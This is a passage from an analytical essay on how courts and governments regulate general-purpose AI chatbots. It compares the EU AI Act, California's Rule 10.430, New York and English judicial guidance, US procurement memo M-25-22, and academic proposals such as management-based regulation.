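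The change to the staff training duty matters most for general chatbots, because Article 4 is the main duty in the Act that already applies when a court clerk opens one. It originally required every provider and deployer to do its best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Lawmakers have weakened this, so organisations must now "take measures to support" that knowledge but needn't guarantee any particular level. The law firm Cooley expects organisations to need less evidence of compliance, although it thinks the substance of the duty remains.

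Two smaller changes could strengthen outside scrutiny. The Commission must now write guidelines on deployers' duties, with particular attention to local public authorities. Equality bodies and similar watchdogs can get a deployer's documents through the AI regulator, which must request them from the deployer if necessary.

### Courts that regulate themselves

California's courts have a rule that applies whatever the software's tier. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), Rule 10.430 required every state court that didn't ban generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover employees, contractors and volunteers in all their work. For judges, it must cover everything except deciding cases. Each policy must:

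- forbid entering confidential or personal information into a "public" AI system
- forbid using AI to discriminate unlawfully
- require reasonable steps to check AI output and correct errors
- require reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content
- require a label naming the AI system on anything given to the public that consists entirely of AI output
- require compliance with other laws and with ethical rules.

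Under the policy, a system is "public" if anyone outside the court can see the data that the court enters or train AI on it, whatever purpose its maker intended. The clerk in the eviction case would break the policy by pasting the tenant's address and bank details into a public chatbot. She could use the same model if the court had bought a version that kept the data private, but she would still have to check the summary.

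The disclosure rule is weak because it covers only documents that consist entirely of AI output. A clerk who rewrites one paragraph needn't add a label, even if 95% of the text is still AI output.

A judge deciding a case has only a separate standard to follow, Standard 10.80, which covers much the same ground but uses "should" instead of "must". The use of AI with the most serious consequences therefore gets the weakest rule. A judge who uses AI to polish a speech for a court ceremony may be under a binding policy, while the same judge using it to draft an eviction ruling is under a recommendation. The likely reason is judicial independence, since courts are wary of telling judges how to reach decisions. Judges still have to follow their code of ethics, and a higher court can reverse them.

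New York's court system went further in an interim policy of October 2025. Judges and staff may use only generative AI products that the court system has approved, and must complete training first. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised the same month, varies by task. It accepts AI for summarising long texts but doesn't recommend it for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge can't verify independently. China's Supreme People's Court holds judges responsible for whatever AI software produces.

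There is little evidence on whether people follow these policies. Sawicki (2026), in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, reports that most of California's 58 superior courts have decided to allow generative AI, but that doesn't show whether clerks check the output. Rule 10.430 doesn't require courts to audit their use of AI or report mistakes, and it sets no penalty. Courts can also comply by copying a model policy word for word. Hill (2025), in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, told the council that its AI task force had published the model that February. This helps a small court with no technical staff, but it also lets a court comply without anyone there thinking about the policy.

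In the best-known test of such a policy, Judge Neals's ban on generative AI for research didn't stop his intern in New Jersey from using ChatGPT. One case can't show how often people break such rules, but it shows that a ban can fail when someone skips the usual review.

### Terms in government contracts

An institution can also regulate AI through what it buys. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, tells US federal agencies how to do this. It came out the same day as M-25-21, the memo on high-impact uses. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from the autumn of 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

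The memo exempts common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, but only if they are widely available to the public and have substantial functions besides AI. It covers general chatbots because AI is their main function. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, though agencies must consider whether to make bidders disclose such use.

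The contract must state who owns what and how the vendor may handle the agency's data. It must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial or public AI on the agency's non-public inputs, or on the resulting outputs, unless the agency explicitly agrees. The vendor may keep data only when reasonably necessary for the contract. A company that sells one chatbot to everyone must therefore treat federal users differently or lose the sale. California's definition of a public system has a similar effect, because a court needs a contract that keeps case files private before it can enter them.

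M-25-22 also deals sensibly with the problem of intended purpose. Before buying a system, an agency must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and judge whether the system is "likely to host high-impact AI use cases". The agency can make this judgment knowing what its staff do. The EU's rule on intended purpose relies instead on the maker, who may not know this.

However, M-25-22 defines high-impact AI carelessly. Its footnote describes such AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses the broader phrase "a principal basis". The footnote defers to M-25-21, but a purchasing officer who reads only M-25-22 could apply too narrow a test.

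These contract terms mostly protect the government by keeping its data private and stopping it from becoming dependent on one vendor. An asylum seeker whose file an official summarised badly isn't a party to the contract and probably can't enforce it.

### The eviction dispute under both approaches

If the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded court and police work, the EU's high-risk tier doesn't cover anyone's use of the chatbot in the dispute, at least while the court and the police use it only ad hoc. California's approach would place binding duties on the clerk and make recommendations to the judge. The officer would have only the duties in the police force's own rules, because Rule 10.430 applies to courts. The lawyer has professional duties but none under the court's policy. No rule of this kind covers the neighbour's own use, so no institution is responsible for checking the answer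 she gets about Friday.

The benefit depends heavily on how many people inside the institution obey. The court in the first example asks for 1,000 summaries a year, and 20 of them contain a serious mistake. Suppose staff who follow the policy catch 95% of mistakes and those who ignore it catch half. If everyone complies, one mistake a year gets through. If a fifth of the summaries go to people who ignore the policy, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 get through. The policy still removes most of the mistakes at 80% compliance, but most of those that remain come from the people who ignore it.

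A product tier has less of this weakness, because a developer that improves a tool improves it for careless users too. But the tier can't protect anyone from tools outside it.

### Proposals for AI with many uses

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, explain why a tool with many uses is hard to regulate by ordinary means. Regulators can prescribe specific precautions, but the same ones won't suit both a recipe and a legal summary. They can set a standard for results, such as a maximum error rate, but would have to monitor performance across a huge number of uses. They can make people pay for harm afterwards, but someone first has to notice the harm and trace it to the tool.

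Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which requires developers and users to identify their own risks, plan for them and keep checking whether the plan works. Food-safety law works this way in many countries. A cannery has to find and monitor the points in its process where contamination could occur, because it knows its machines better than an inspector does. California's rule for courts is a light version of this approach, which sets six minimum requirements and leaves courts a good deal of freedom beyond them.

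Some evidence suggests that the method works for a while. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear compared American factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in other states. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases more, but the difference faded after about six years. The result may not transfer to AI, because toxic releases are easier to measure than the quality of summaries. Coglianese and Crum accept that their approach needs vigilant regulators with enough money and skilled staff, and a court that supervises itself has no such regulator.

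Other scholars would concentrate on specific uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose models and systems make a poor target for regulation because their many uses share no single regulatory aim, so the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". It recommends regulating applications and their effects instead. The criticism of breadth also applies to California's phrase "reasonable steps", which covers both a clerk's list of witnesses and a draft eviction order. Rules for institutions can address this by naming tasks, as the English guidance does. A court is well placed to name them because, unlike the chatbot's maker, it knows which tasks it has.

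Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI's risks are so wide-ranging that lawmakers should regulate it as a technology as well as in its particular applications. They wrote before Coglianese and Crum, but their argument exposes a limit of management-based rules, which work only on organisations that can be made to write a plan, and not on a gang that uses a model to attack a bank.

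The missing regulator for courts could have a limited role. A state's judicial council could check every citation in a random sample of each court's orders. If 2% of a court's orders contained an invented case, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 about a 95% chance. Judicial independence is a weak objection because checking whether a cited case exists doesn't interfere with a judge's reasoning. These checks would miss subtler errors, such as a summary that omits the tenant's best argument, which an auditor could find only by reading the file.
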